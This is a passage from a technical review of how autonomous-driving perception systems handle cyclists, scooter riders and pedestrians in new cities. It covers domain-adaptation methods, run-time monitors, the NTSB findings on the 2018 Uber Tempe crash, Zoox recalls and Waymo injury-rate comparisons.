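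MTR's errors were largest for two-wheelers (here, scooters and motorcycles), whichever dataset it was trained on. When it was trained on Waymo's data, its error for two-wheelers was more than twice its error for cars and other vehicles. Pedestrian errors were small, mainly because pedestrians don't travel far, but they had the largest proportional increase, about elevenfold, when MTR was trained on Waymo's data instead of HetroD.

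Chen and colleagues then tested two planners that follow fixed rules and so have no training data to be wrong about. The Intelligent Driver Model sets its speed by the gap to whatever is ahead. PDM-Closed is a stronger planner from nuPlan, a benchmark recorded mostly in traffic that keeps to lanes. Each drove a simulated car through 4,420 situations from HetroD:

| | Intelligent Driver Model | PDM-Closed |
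|---|---|---|
| Overall score on nuPlan (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Overall score on HetroD | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| At-fault collision rate on nuPlan | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| At-fault collision rate on HetroD | 7.4% | 4.0% |
| Side contacts with vulnerable road users on HetroD | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| Frontal contacts with vulnerable road users on HetroD | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Both planners hit vulnerable road users from the side several times as often as from the front. They keep close to the middle of the lane and rely mainly on what is ahead, so they are poorly equipped to respond to a scooter coming up alongside. Chen and colleagues switched off the penalty for leaving the road because the planners kept to the middle of the lane so rigidly that, on very narrow streets, the penalty would have hidden their other failures.

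The collision rates are probably higher than they would be in real traffic. The other road users replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react to the simulated car, so a rider who would have braked or swerved in real life rode straight into it.

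## Experiments on closing the gap

Labelling thousands of scans by hand in every new city would close much of the transfer gap, but it is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for alternatives. The largest measured gains for cyclists come from training on data from the target domain, even when other detectors supply the labels. Methods that use no target data have improved detection of cars much more than of cyclists.

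### Training on target data without hand labels

Recording a new city is cheap, because a test car only has to drive through it. Self-training turns these unlabelled recordings into training data by treating the detector's own confident output as if it were correct. A well-known version for lidar is ST3D, which Yang, Shi and colleagues published in 2021. In outline, it works like this:

1. Train a detector on labelled source data, randomly enlarging or shrinking the road users so that the detector relies less on their usual sizes.
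2. Run the detector on unlabelled scans from the target.
3. Keep the confident boxes as pseudo-labels, which take the place of labels drawn by people. Ignore the doubtful boxes, so that they count neither as road users nor as background.
4. Train the detector further on the pseudo-labels.
5. Go back to step 2 with the improved detector.

The random resizing addresses the mismatch in car sizes between Germany and the United States. *From Dataset to Real-world* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared a later version, ST3D++, with a method that only corrects for object size. With a very small set of unlabelled target scans, ST3D++ scored 21.0 mAP on cars, pedestrians and trucks, while the size correction scored 12.1. The comparison did not include cyclists.

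Self-training is riskier for cyclists than for cars. Suppose the detector gives a half-hidden cyclist a score of 10% and a box needs 60% to become a pseudo-label. If the method discards the box, the next round of training treats the rider as background and lowers the scores of similar riders further. As the theory section showed, a detector trained in a city with few cyclists scores doubtful riders too low where cyclists are common, so self-training can lose many riders where detecting them matters most. Some automatic labelling systems drop cyclists deliberately, including MS3D++, which discards them while refining its labels.

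*Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* tests a version of MS3D++ that keeps them. Researchers in Munich recorded bike paths, bicycle streets and ordinary roads from FUSE-Bike, a bicycle with two lidars. Several detectors labelled the recordings, instead of one detector labelling its own training data. They had been trained on different datasets, from Waymo, nuScenes and Lyft, so they were less likely to miss the same objects. The system merged boxes that clustered together and used a tracker to link the merged boxes across frames.

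The researchers then took four detectors trained on nuScenes and fine-tuned them on 941 frames with these automatic labels. They tested each detector before and after on frames that people had checked:

| Detector | Cyclists: before | Cyclists: after | Pedestrians: before | Pedestrians: after | Vehicles: before | Vehicles: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 48.9 | 74.4 | 27.9 | 59.7 | 68.5 | 81.3 |
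| SECOND-MH | 47.0 | 73.5 | 44.1 | 68.3 | 78.6 | 80.7 |
| TransFusion-L | 58.4 | 77.7 | 49.7 | 69.8 | 78.8 | 83.8 |
| VoxelNeXt | 59.5 | 77.7 | 51.8 | 70.5 | 79.3 | 83.5 |

Fine-tuning raised every detector's cyclist score by at least 18 points. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst scores from 12.5 points to 4.2, which made the choice of detector less important.

The automatic labels scored only 60.2 on cyclists, well below the detectors trained on them. This is possible because the labels' main fault was missing riders. If the labelling system misses riders more or less at random, the detector still trains on many labelled riders who look like the missing ones, and it can learn to find both. The comparison probably favours the detectors somewhat, because AP rewards correct low-confidence boxes, most of which a cautious labelling system leaves out.

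The test set is small, with 365 cyclist boxes in 86 frames from three 15-second recordings. At two frames per second, a rider in view for five seconds produces ten boxes, so there may be only about 40 different cyclists. The annotators also created the test boxes by correcting the automatic labels, so these boxes may share some biases with the labels used to train the detectors. Neither problem is likely to explain a gain of 18 points or more, but together they make the small differences between the fine-tuned detectors meaningless.

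Fine-tuning could have corrected two problems without making the detectors any better in crowds. FUSE-Bike's lidars sit lower than a car's, and from that height the detectors often mistook poles and bushes for pedestrians. nuScenes also puts ridden and parked bicycles in one class, so the detectors may have had to relearn what counts as a cyclist. The experiment is good evidence that automatic labels can adapt a detector to a new sensor and a new city together. A car with a roof-mounted lidar might have a smaller gap on the same streets and gain less from fine-tuning.

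### What hand labels add

Goren and Caesar (2025), in *BikeScenes*, made a similar move from car to bicycle in Delft, but with hand-drawn labels. Their model does segmentation, giving a class to every laser point instead of drawing boxes. The score is again an IoU, here the number of points correctly given a class divided by the number that have that class in the labels, the output or both.

The 3,021 labelled scans cover about five minutes of riding on a 1.3-kilometre loop around the university campus. A model trained only on SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with a label for each point, had a mean IoU of 13.8 on the test stretches and an IoU of 0.0 on cyclists. Fine-tuning on part of the loop raised the mean to 63.6 and the cyclist score to 87.5.

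The first model probably failed because of the lidar, which was a different type from KITTI's and sat on the front of a bicycle instead of the roof of a car. The failure had little to do with cyclists in particular, since the model also scored only 44 on roads and 45 on buildings, which look much the same in Germany and the Netherlands.

Goren and Caesar also trained a model on the Delft data alone, which shows how much the German data contributed. These are scores on the validation stretches:

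| Training data | Mean IoU | Cyclist IoU |
|---|---|---|
| SemanticKITTI | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| Delft loop | 53.3 | 59.1 |
| SemanticKITTI, then Delft loop | 58.6 | 65.2 |

A few minutes of local data did most of the work, and the much larger German dataset added about five points.

The scores varied widely even within the loop. The same fine-tuned model scored 65.2 on cyclists at the corners used for validation and 87.5 on the straight stretches used for testing. Its score on parked bicycles fell from 80.2 at the corners to 26.9 on the straight stretches. With so few scans, one rack of bicycles can change a score a lot, so the 87.5 is a poor estimate of how the model would do elsewhere in Delft. On an unlabelled street about 600 metres away, the model still handled cars and buildings well, but it sometimes split a cyclist seen from the side into a rider and a parked bicycle.

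### Removing what the detector doesn't need

A developer may have no recordings from the next city at all. One remedy is to withhold information that is likely to mislead the detector there. A lidar detector normally receives the coordinates of each laser point relative to the car, so it can learn patterns that hold only for one sensor, such as the height at which the points on a car roof usually appear. Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2025), in *GBlobs*, replaced the coordinates with a description of local shape:

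1. Divide the space around the car into small blocks called voxels, here 10 × 10 × 15 cm.
2. Find the mean position of the *N* points in each voxel:

 μ = (1/N) Σ pᵢ

3. Calculate their covariance, a 3 × 3 table of how far the points spread in each direction:

 Σ_cov = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − μ)(pᵢ − μ)ᵀ

4. Give the detector the covariance and the mean position in local coordinates, 12 numbers in total.

Points on a car door spread out along its surface but hardly at all at right angles to it. Points on a bicycle's frame spread mostly along the tube. These patterns are the same wherever the object is, and the detector can still place it because the voxels form a grid. Malić and colleagues tested a detector called Voxel R-CNN with ordinary coordinates and with GBlobs. The AP scores are:

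| Trained on | Tested on | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | KITTI | 19.3 → 78.8 | 64.0 → 66.0 | 57.1 → 58.7 | 46.8 → 67.8 |
| nuScenes | KITTI | 28.8 → 54.0 | 18.7 → 33.2 | 15.8 → 25.7 | 21.1 → 37.6 |
| Waymo | nuScenes | 19.1 → 20.1 | 8.4 → 9.1 | 0.6 → 5.1 | 9.4 → 11.4 |

The 21 mAP that GBlobs gained when training on Waymo and testing on KITTI came almost entirely from cars, while the score for cyclists rose by 1.6 points. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, giving each detected car its true size produced a similar jump for cars, so GBlobs may work largely by helping the detector judge how big a car is. Cyclist detection had less to gain from that. When training on nuScenes and testing on KITTI, the cyclist score rose by ten points, but the final score of 25.7 is still low.

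The method needs several points in a voxel to describe a shape. A single point has no spread, so its covariance is zero, and two points define only a line. Malić and colleagues found that 94% of the occupied voxels in nuScenes hold only one or two points. The covariance in those voxels carries almost no information, which explains the small gain from Waymo to nuScenes.

Lidars as sparse as the one in nuScenes are expected to disappear from cars soon. But with any lidar, a rider at 60 metres returns about a ninth as many points as at 20 metres, so the weakness seen with sparse lidars could reappear for distant cyclists even with a denser sensor.

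GBlobs also improved joint training on several datasets. With three source datasets and ONCE as the target, it scored 37.8 mAP, compared with a corrected 32.3 for the earlier method, MDT3D. Malić and colleagues confirm that the previous MDT3D figure of 38.2 was a miscalculation. ONCE is the most useful of these targets because it contains many cyclists, but the score averages all classes, so the effect on two-wheelers is unknown.

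### Making the training task harder

Rist, Triess and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion*, leave the input alone and ask more of the model during training. The model receives one lidar scan, as usual, but has to predict parts of the scene that the scan missed. The training targets come from the source data in three steps:

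1. Combine successive scans in one map, using the car's recorded motion to line them up.
2. Remove the points on moving objects from every scan except the current one, because they would otherwise leave trails across the map.
3. Choose points along each laser beam between the sensor and the first thing it hit, and label them as free space.

A model can't do this task by memorising the pattern that one lidar leaves on the road. It has to learn something about the surfaces themselves. After training, the free-space output can be dropped, so the extra task doesn't slow the car's computer. These are mean IoU scores for segmentation in places where the model had not trained:

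| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training | With scene completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Waymo | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| Waymo | nuScenes | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| nuScenes | KITTI | 48.7 | 47.2 |
| Waymo | KITTI | 49.2 | 47.5 |
| KITTI | nuScenes | 36.4 | 34.5 |
| KITTI | Waymo | 36.3 | 36.0 |

The method improved transfer between nuScenes and Waymo but slightly hurt every transfer involving KITTI. Rist and colleagues suggest that the first two cover mainly dense urban areas, while KITTI mixes city streets with highways and less populated areas. When they grouped the classes differently, the transfers between KITTI and nuScenes improved by one to four points, so the small losses aren't a firm result. Even the best transfer to Waymo's data scored about 22 points below a model trained on that data.

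These scores are averages over about ten classes, including the road surface and vegetation, so they don't show how well the model finds cyclists. Cyclists will probably benefit less, because step 2 removes a moving rider from all but the current scan. The map therefore contains extra points for parked cars, kerbs and walls but none for people riding past. Better recognition of the road surface might still help indirectly, by making it easier to separate a bicycle's wheels from the ground.

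### Learning from five examples

Labelling a handful of objects in a new city takes little time, and it is the only remedy so far that can add a missing class. Li and colleagues tested this with KITTI as the target. They first trained detectors on cars, pedestrians and trucks from nuScenes or Waymo, then gave them five labelled examples of every class in KITTI, including cyclists. So few examples are not enough for ordinary fine-tuning, so the method draws on cameras as well:

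1. An image-and-language model searches the camera image for each class by name, and a second model outlines what it finds.
2. The system collects the laser points inside each outline and fits a box of the class's average size to them. It centres a cyclist's box on the points, but for a car it moves the points towards the sides of the box that face the lidar.
3. The detector compares each candidate object with a prototype of every class, a set of typical features learned with the help of the five examples.

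Li and colleagues repeated each experiment five times. The average AP scores for cyclists were:

| Source | Detector | Ordinary fine-tuning | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Voxel R-CNN | 4.6 | 18.3 |
| nuScenes | PV-RCNN++ | 11.2 | 18.1 |
| Waymo | Voxel R-CNN | 25.5 | 30.5 |

The method beat ordinary fine-tuning each time, but its scores are too low for a car to rely on. The model had also been trained to learn from small samples of other classes in the source data, including bicycles, so cyclists were not entirely new to it.

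In the GBlobs experiments, Voxel R-CNN with ordinary coordinates scored 57.1 on KITTI's cyclists after training on Waymo's cyclists, without any KITTI examples. That is nearly twice the 30.5 it reached with the new method and five local examples. If the source dataset contains a class, using its labels is the better start. A few local examples are most useful for classes the source lacks, such as cargo bikes or auto-rickshaws.

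More training examples per class improve detection. Li and colleagues started with a model trained on nuScenes, then varied the number of examples per class and measured mean average precision (mAP) on the four classes missing from the first round of training: vans, seated people, cyclists and trams.

| Labelled examples per class | mAP on the four new classes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 11.7 |
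| 10 | 12.2 |
| 20 | 17.5 |
| 40 | 21.6 |
| All of KITTI's training data | 18.4 |

With 40 examples per class, the detector did better on these classes than one trained on all of KITTI. Li and colleagues say this is because common classes dominate the full dataset and the image model helps to find the rare ones. The result is encouraging because a company could quickly record 40 different cargo bikes in a Dutch city, but the detector still found almost no seated people, and a new type of vehicle might be as hard to detect.

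### Synthetic road users

When there are too few real examples, developers can make artificial ones. Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, put computer-generated faces on a 3D model of a pedestrian, placed the results in simulated streets and added the simulated data to real training data. They tested a camera detector on KITTI and on BDD100K, a collection of American dashcam images, and a lidar detector on KITTI and on A2D2, a German dataset. The scores are AP for pedestrians:

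| Detector | Tested on | Real data only | Real and synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | KITTI | 88.0 | 91.7 |
| Camera | BDD100K | 67.3 | 70.0 |
| Lidar | KITTI | 48.0 | 45.2 |
| Lidar | A2D2 | 34.4 | 27.5 |

The synthetic data improved the camera detector and made the lidar detector worse. Bhowmick and colleagues attribute the decline to differences between simulated and real point clouds, such as point density. The extra pedestrians may also have given the lidar detector little new to learn, because a new face changes a camera image but not the shape that a lidar measures.

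Part of the camera detector's gain may come from having more images, because the mixed training sets were twice as large. When Bhowmick and colleagues instead replaced half of the real images with synthetic ones, keeping the total the same, the score fell from 88.0 to 45.1 on KITTI and from 68.7 to 54.9 on BDD100K.

In that experiment, a camera detector trained on KITTI scored 11.1 on BDD100K, and 18.4 when half of its training images were synthetic. A detector trained on BDD100K's own images scored 67.3, so the synthetic images closed only a small part of the gap between the two datasets.

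All of these scores are for pedestrians. Synthetic cargo bikes would need varied frames, loads and riding positions, since cargo bikes differ much more in shape than in surface. A simulator could also make them block one another from view, which MDT3D's pasted riders didn't do. It is still unclear whether a detector would then do better in a real crowd, and the lidar results are a reason for caution.

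### Searching for objects by name

All the remedies above still leave a fixed list of classes. An open-vocabulary detector takes written names instead, so an engineer can enter "cargo bike" without retraining it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one called WildDet3D, which predicts 3D boxes from a single camera image. One part of the model turns the name into numbers that it can match against regions of the image, and another estimates the distance to each part of the scene. The model combines the two to predict each object's position, size and orientation. It can also use measured distances, such as those from lidar.

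They tested it zero-shot on Argoverse 2, an American driving dataset with 26 classes in this test. The main score combines AP with three average errors, for position, orientation and size:

ODS = (3 × AP + (1 − position error) + (1 − orientation error) + (1 − size error)) / 6

| Model | AP | Position error | Orientation error | Size error | ODS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-MOOD, the best earlier model | 14.7 | 0.755 | 0.580 | 0.680 | 23.8 |
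| WildDet3D | 43.4 | 0.714 | 0.526 | 0.645 | 40.3 |

WildDet3D nearly tripled AP but reduced the average position error by only about 5%. It is therefore much better at finding objects but only slightly better at estimating their positions, which is a problem on a street where half a metre determines whether a cyclist is in the car's path. Using measured distances raised its ODS on this dataset by only 0.1.

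"Zero-shot" here means only that the model had not trained on Argoverse 2. Its training data included driving images from KITTI and nuScenes, so it had already trained on cars, pedestrians and bicycles from similar streets. An average over 26 classes also doesn't show how well it detects riders.

A separate test on everyday photographs better shows how models handle rare objects. Huang and colleagues built a training set of about a million images with 13,500 kinds of object. Other models proposed 3D boxes, and people or an automatic scorer chose among them. Adding this and other data to the training raised the score on the rarest categories from 9.0 to 28.3, so training on many named kinds of object evidently helps a model with uncommon ones. However, most of the photographs show indoor scenes or nature, and none of the scores measures how well the model handles cargo bikes in traffic.

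Someone also has to think of the names. An engineer in Amsterdam would list "cargo bike" but might not think of "man on a unicycle" or "bicycle towing a canoe". A longer list would catch more of these but could also cause more false alarms, because each extra name is another chance to match something that isn't there.

### Marking space as filled

Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates whether each one is filled, without identifying what fills it. Lidar can supply the training labels automatically. If a laser pulse comes back from 12 metres away, the cells along its path are free and the cell at 12 metres is filled. The cells behind that point are unknown, so in a crowd one rider can leave a long stretch of unknown cells behind them.

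Rist and colleagues use this idea to produce their free-space labels, but only to train a segmentation model, not to plan a car's path. The labels have an important advantage for unusual vehicles because they don't depend on anyone labelling the vehicle. An ordinary detector learns to ignore delivery bikes if they are unlabelled in its training data, whereas occupancy training uses the laser points on a bike to mark its cells as filled.

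A planner can use filled cells to avoid a collision, but Li and colleagues argue that labelling every new object "Others" is often not enough to decide what the car should do. The class matters most for predicting what the object will do next.

A cargo bike stopped at the kerb may be parked, or its rider may be waiting to cross, in which case the car should expect it to move. A parked bike and a waiting one can look like the same block of filled cells with a speed of zero. A car travelling at 30 km/h reaches a bike 16 metres away in 1.9 seconds. If the rider sets off when the car is at that distance and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, the bike moves about 1.8 metres before the car arrives, which could be enough to enter the car's path. A planner that treats the block as a fixed obstacle does not allow for this movement.

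For a moving object, the car can estimate a speed for each cell by comparing successive grids. The planner then has the speed of a block 20 metres ahead, say 15 km/h, but no information about whether it can stop suddenly, swerve around a pothole or make a hook turn. Two cyclists riding side by side may also merge into one block. The car then has no separate track for each rider and can't predict that one will turn off while the other goes straight on. Occupancy is therefore most useful as a backup to a detector. It can keep the car from hitting an object the detector missed, while the detector's classes and tracks support prediction.

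### Warning the car about unfamiliar input

A car could also try to recognise when its detector can't handle a situation, and slow down. A run-time monitor checks for this by scoring how unfamiliar each object or whole scene is and raising an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

The detector's class probabilities are a poor basis for such a score. In the cargo-bike example in the theory section, lowering every raw score *z* by 5 points left all the probabilities the same. One alternative uses the raw scores before they become percentages:

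familiarity = ln Σ exp(zⱼ)

For the four scores in that example (2.0, 0.5, 2.2 and 1.5), familiarity is 3.1. If every score is 5 points lower, familiarity drops to −1.9, a difference that a monitor could detect. This works only if unfamiliar objects produce low raw scores. A cargo bike that closely resembles a small car may produce high ones, and the detector is then wrong without any warning.

Researchers usually score monitors in two ways. The first is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar object gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect monitor gives 100%. The second is the false-alarm rate at 95% recall, which is the share of familiar objects that trigger the monitor when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

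A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5% sounds good, but it would be hard to use in a crowd. If the alarms for different road users are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among *n* familiar road users is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

The chance of at least one false alarm is 23% with five road users in view and 79% with 30, so a car that slowed for every alarm would slow down almost constantly in dense traffic. To keep the chance at 1% with 30 road users in view, the false-alarm rate per road user would have to be about 0.03%.

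Most of the alarms would also be false. Suppose 0.3% of road users belong to types missing from the training data, as in the earlier Good–Turing example. Among 1,000 road users, the monitor catches about 2.9 of the three unfamiliar ones and raises about 50 false alarms, so only one alarm in 18 is correct. In a city where 2.5% of road users belong to missing types, about one in three is correct. AUROC and the false-alarm rate don't reflect this difference because they don't depend on how common unfamiliar objects are.

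Crowding could raise the false-alarm rate. A cyclist half-hidden behind another may look unfamiliar to a detector trained on sparse traffic, even though cyclists are an ordinary class. A benchmark that covers only new classes counts the resulting alert as a false alarm, but the alert may be a useful safety warning because the detector is less reliable with half-hidden riders. A test therefore has to state whether the monitor should flag only new kinds of object or any object the detector is likely to get wrong.

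Scoring whole scenes instead of single objects avoids multiplying alarms but creates a different problem. A network can easily learn to tell two cities apart. A monitor that learned only this would have an excellent AUROC when tested on scenes from both cities, but in the new city it would raise an alarm on every street, including those where the detector works well.

A monitor that scores only the detector's boxes can't warn about a rider the detector hasn't boxed. Occupancy could help, because occupied cells on the road that no box covers may be a missed road user. Engineers would have to test this in dense traffic, with enough unusual vehicles to measure misses and enough ordinary cyclists to measure false alarms.

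## Crash investigations and crash rates of driverless fleets

Researchers count a detector's misses on recordings, where a miss harms nobody. A crash also involves prediction, planning, braking and the people in and around the car. Investigators with access to the car's logs can often work out which part failed. Crash rates measure how often people get hurt over millions of miles, but they give little information about the causes.

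### A woman wheeling a bicycle in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a multi-lane road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the road was dry and lit. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 70 km/h, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

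The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the system classified the woman and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
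| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

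The radar detected her when the car was roughly 110 metres away, and the system kept tracking her until the crash. However, it never classified her as a pedestrian, and each change of class reset its prediction of her path. The prediction software worked like this:

1. It gave each object a goal that was typical of its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally follow the lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal.
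2. It combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path.
3. If the class changed, it dropped the earlier positions and treated the object as new.

The system needed at least two positions to calculate a speed, so after most changes of class it predicted that the woman would stay where she was. When a class lasted long enough for the system to collect new positions, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car. She was actually walking steadily towards the car's lane.

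Even correctly classifying the pedestrian might not have been enough to predict the crossing, because the system didn't assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a path from a pedestrian's speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

Perception failed to classify her consistently, but the more damaging failure was in prediction, which discarded her earlier positions. Those positions would have shown that something was moving towards the car's lane, even without a stable classification.

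The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but its planning software made things worse by delaying braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash entirely; otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

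A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that a correct prediction when the system first classified the woman as a bicycle would have left the car just enough room to stop. The car was then about 50 metres away from her and needed about 42 metres to stop within the system's own limits on braking. When the system identified the danger, the car was about 22 metres away.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's class changes, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original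 impact and prevented the crash. Each company was testing its own product, and Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors.

The NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. She looked down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react.

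Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so the street was familiar. The difficulty was a road user who combined two ordinary classes. The Tempe crash was therefore a long-tail case on a wide road, and it involved software that is now more than eight years old. It is useful mainly as evidence of how a perception error can grow. A system that discarded an object's movement history whenever it reclassified the object would probably do even worse in a crowd, where riders repeatedly disappear behind one another.

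### An e-scooter rider beside a Zoox robotaxi

On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco collided with an empty driverless taxi belonging to Zoox, a company owned by Amazon. The rider fell next to the car and had minor injuries. The car then moved but did not touch the rider again.

Zoox gave two slightly different accounts of the first impact. Claims Journal (2025) quotes an early statement that the car was turning at low speed when the scooter hit it. In the recall it later filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, Zoox stated that the car had already stopped. If the car was turning, it may have predicted the rider's path badly or planned a poor turn, but if it had stopped, it could probably have done little to avoid the collision.

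The recall concerned the car's behaviour after the collision. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a Zoox car that was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second could lose track of a person lying right beside it and then drive off. This perception failure didn't cause the original collision. Zoox paused its driverless service, and by 21 May it had updated the software on all 270 affected vehicles.

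A detector can therefore detect e-scooter riders reliably in traffic and still miss one who has fallen over. Someone lying next to a wheel has a different shape from a rider, and the car's own body may hide part of the person from its sensors. Benchmarks that test the detection of riders at 20 or 40 metres would not reveal this failure.

NHTSA has published Zoox's account of an April 2024 crash involving a test car with a safety driver. A motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind the car and crossed from the left to the right of its lane. The software detected the motorcycle but misjudged its path and wrongly predicted a collision. The car braked hard, and the motorcycle ran into the back of it.

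Zoox also issued a recall in May 2025 after a robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* attributes the fault to an "inaccurately confident prediction" of how another vehicle would behave as it edged out of a driveway. That failure could occur at speeds above 40 mph, much faster than traffic on a crowded street.

Uber suppressed braking to avoid reacting to false alarms, and its car killed someone in Tempe. But unnecessary braking can also injure people, especially in dense traffic, where motorcycles and scooters often ride close behind cars. In the motorcycle crash, the rider hit a Zoox car that had braked for a false alarm.

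### Hidden cyclists and opening doors

In February 2024, a driverless Waymo car hit a cyclist at a four-way stop in San Francisco. According to Waymo, the car waited for a large truck to cross the junction and then moved off. The cyclist had been following the truck, hidden behind it, and turned left across the car's path. The car braked hard when he came into view but still hit him, causing minor injuries.

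If that account is right, a better detector would not have helped much, because the truck blocked the view. A more cautious planner could have helped by allowing for the possibility that someone was following the truck and waiting until the space behind it was visible. But waiting longer at every junction would slow the car down, and drivers behind might not expect the delay.

Passengers can also cause a collision after the car has stopped. A cyclist alleges in a 2025 lawsuit against Waymo that a passenger in San Francisco opened a Waymo car's door into her path, and that she was thrown into a second Waymo car. She also alleges that a system meant to warn passengers about approaching cyclists failed.

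Responsibility in such a case depends on details that only the car's logs could show. If the car warned the passenger and the passenger opened the door anyway, the cause was passenger behaviour. If the rear sensors missed the cyclist, the cause was a perception failure. If the car stopped where its doors opened into a cycle lane, planning contributed even if everything else worked.

Some door collisions may also be missing from Waymo's comparisons with human drivers. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, so a cyclist who swerves around a door and falls isn't counted. It also leaves out crashes involving its cars while they are parked in a valid space, such as when they wait at the kerb for their next customer. How this rule applies when a passenger is getting out at the kerb is unclear. Police data on human drivers have similar gaps, so the exclusions don't necessarily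 favour Waymo, but they make the published rates a poor measure of how often robotaxi doors endanger cyclists.

### Waymo's injury rates

Waymo has published by far the most detailed crash statistics of the companies covered here. It takes the number of its cars involved in crashes that injured anyone, regardless of fault, and compares it with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The newest figures from Waymo cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

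| Type of injury crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcycle | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63% to 92% |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

The intervals in the last column come from a separate calculation on Waymo's counts. It uses the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events, and treats the benchmark as exact, so the true uncertainty is larger.

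Even so, all three reductions are too large to be chance. They also agree with a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles that Waymo's researchers published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. According to Waymo, the study found 82% fewer injury crashes with cyclists, 82% fewer with motorcyclists and 92% fewer with pedestrians. The study had much less data, with only 48 injury crashes of all types, according to Electrek's *Waymo says its robotaxis are up to 25x safer for pedestrians* (2025).

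The numbers for cyclists are still small. An earlier edition of Waymo's figures, up to March 2026, listed nine cyclist crashes, against a benchmark of 56. Over the next three months the fleet drove another 51 million miles, and the count stayed at nine. The earlier rate implied about two more crashes, with roughly a 13% chance of none. With two more, the reduction would now be 83% instead of 86%, so changes of a few points between editions mean very little.

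The injury category also doesn't distinguish a graze from a broken pelvis. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, but that figure combines all road users. None of its crash types separates e-scooter riders from other people, so these tables can't be used to calculate a rate for e-scooter riders.

### How fair the human benchmark is

Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records and traffic mileage in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles, excludes motorways, and adjusts the result for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have eight injury crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and two in the outskirts. If they do a fifth of their driving in the centre, they average 3.2. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving in the centre, human drivers covering the same streets would average 6.2.

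If the fleet in this example has one injury crash per million miles, its rate is 69% below the city average and 84% below the adjusted average. The second comparison is fairer because the fleet drives on harder streets. But it adjusts for car traffic, not for the number of cyclists, which can differ greatly between two nearby streets with the same number of cars. It also can't adjust for time of day, since the mileage data are annual averages.

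Waymo also raises the injury crash figures for human drivers because it assumes that 32% of these crashes are not reported to police. The 32% is a national estimate for all injury crashes, not specifically those involving cyclists. Without this correction, the benchmark for cyclist crashes would fall from 65 to about 44, but the reduction would still be 80%, compared with 86% with the correction. The reduction would fall to about 73% for motorcyclists and 89% for pedestrians.

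Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Attentive, sober drivers would be a harder standard, and arguably the right one for deciding whether a car is good enough. Waymo says it can't calculate that benchmark because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. The existing benchmark is suitable for judging whether replacing the current mix of drivers reduces injuries.

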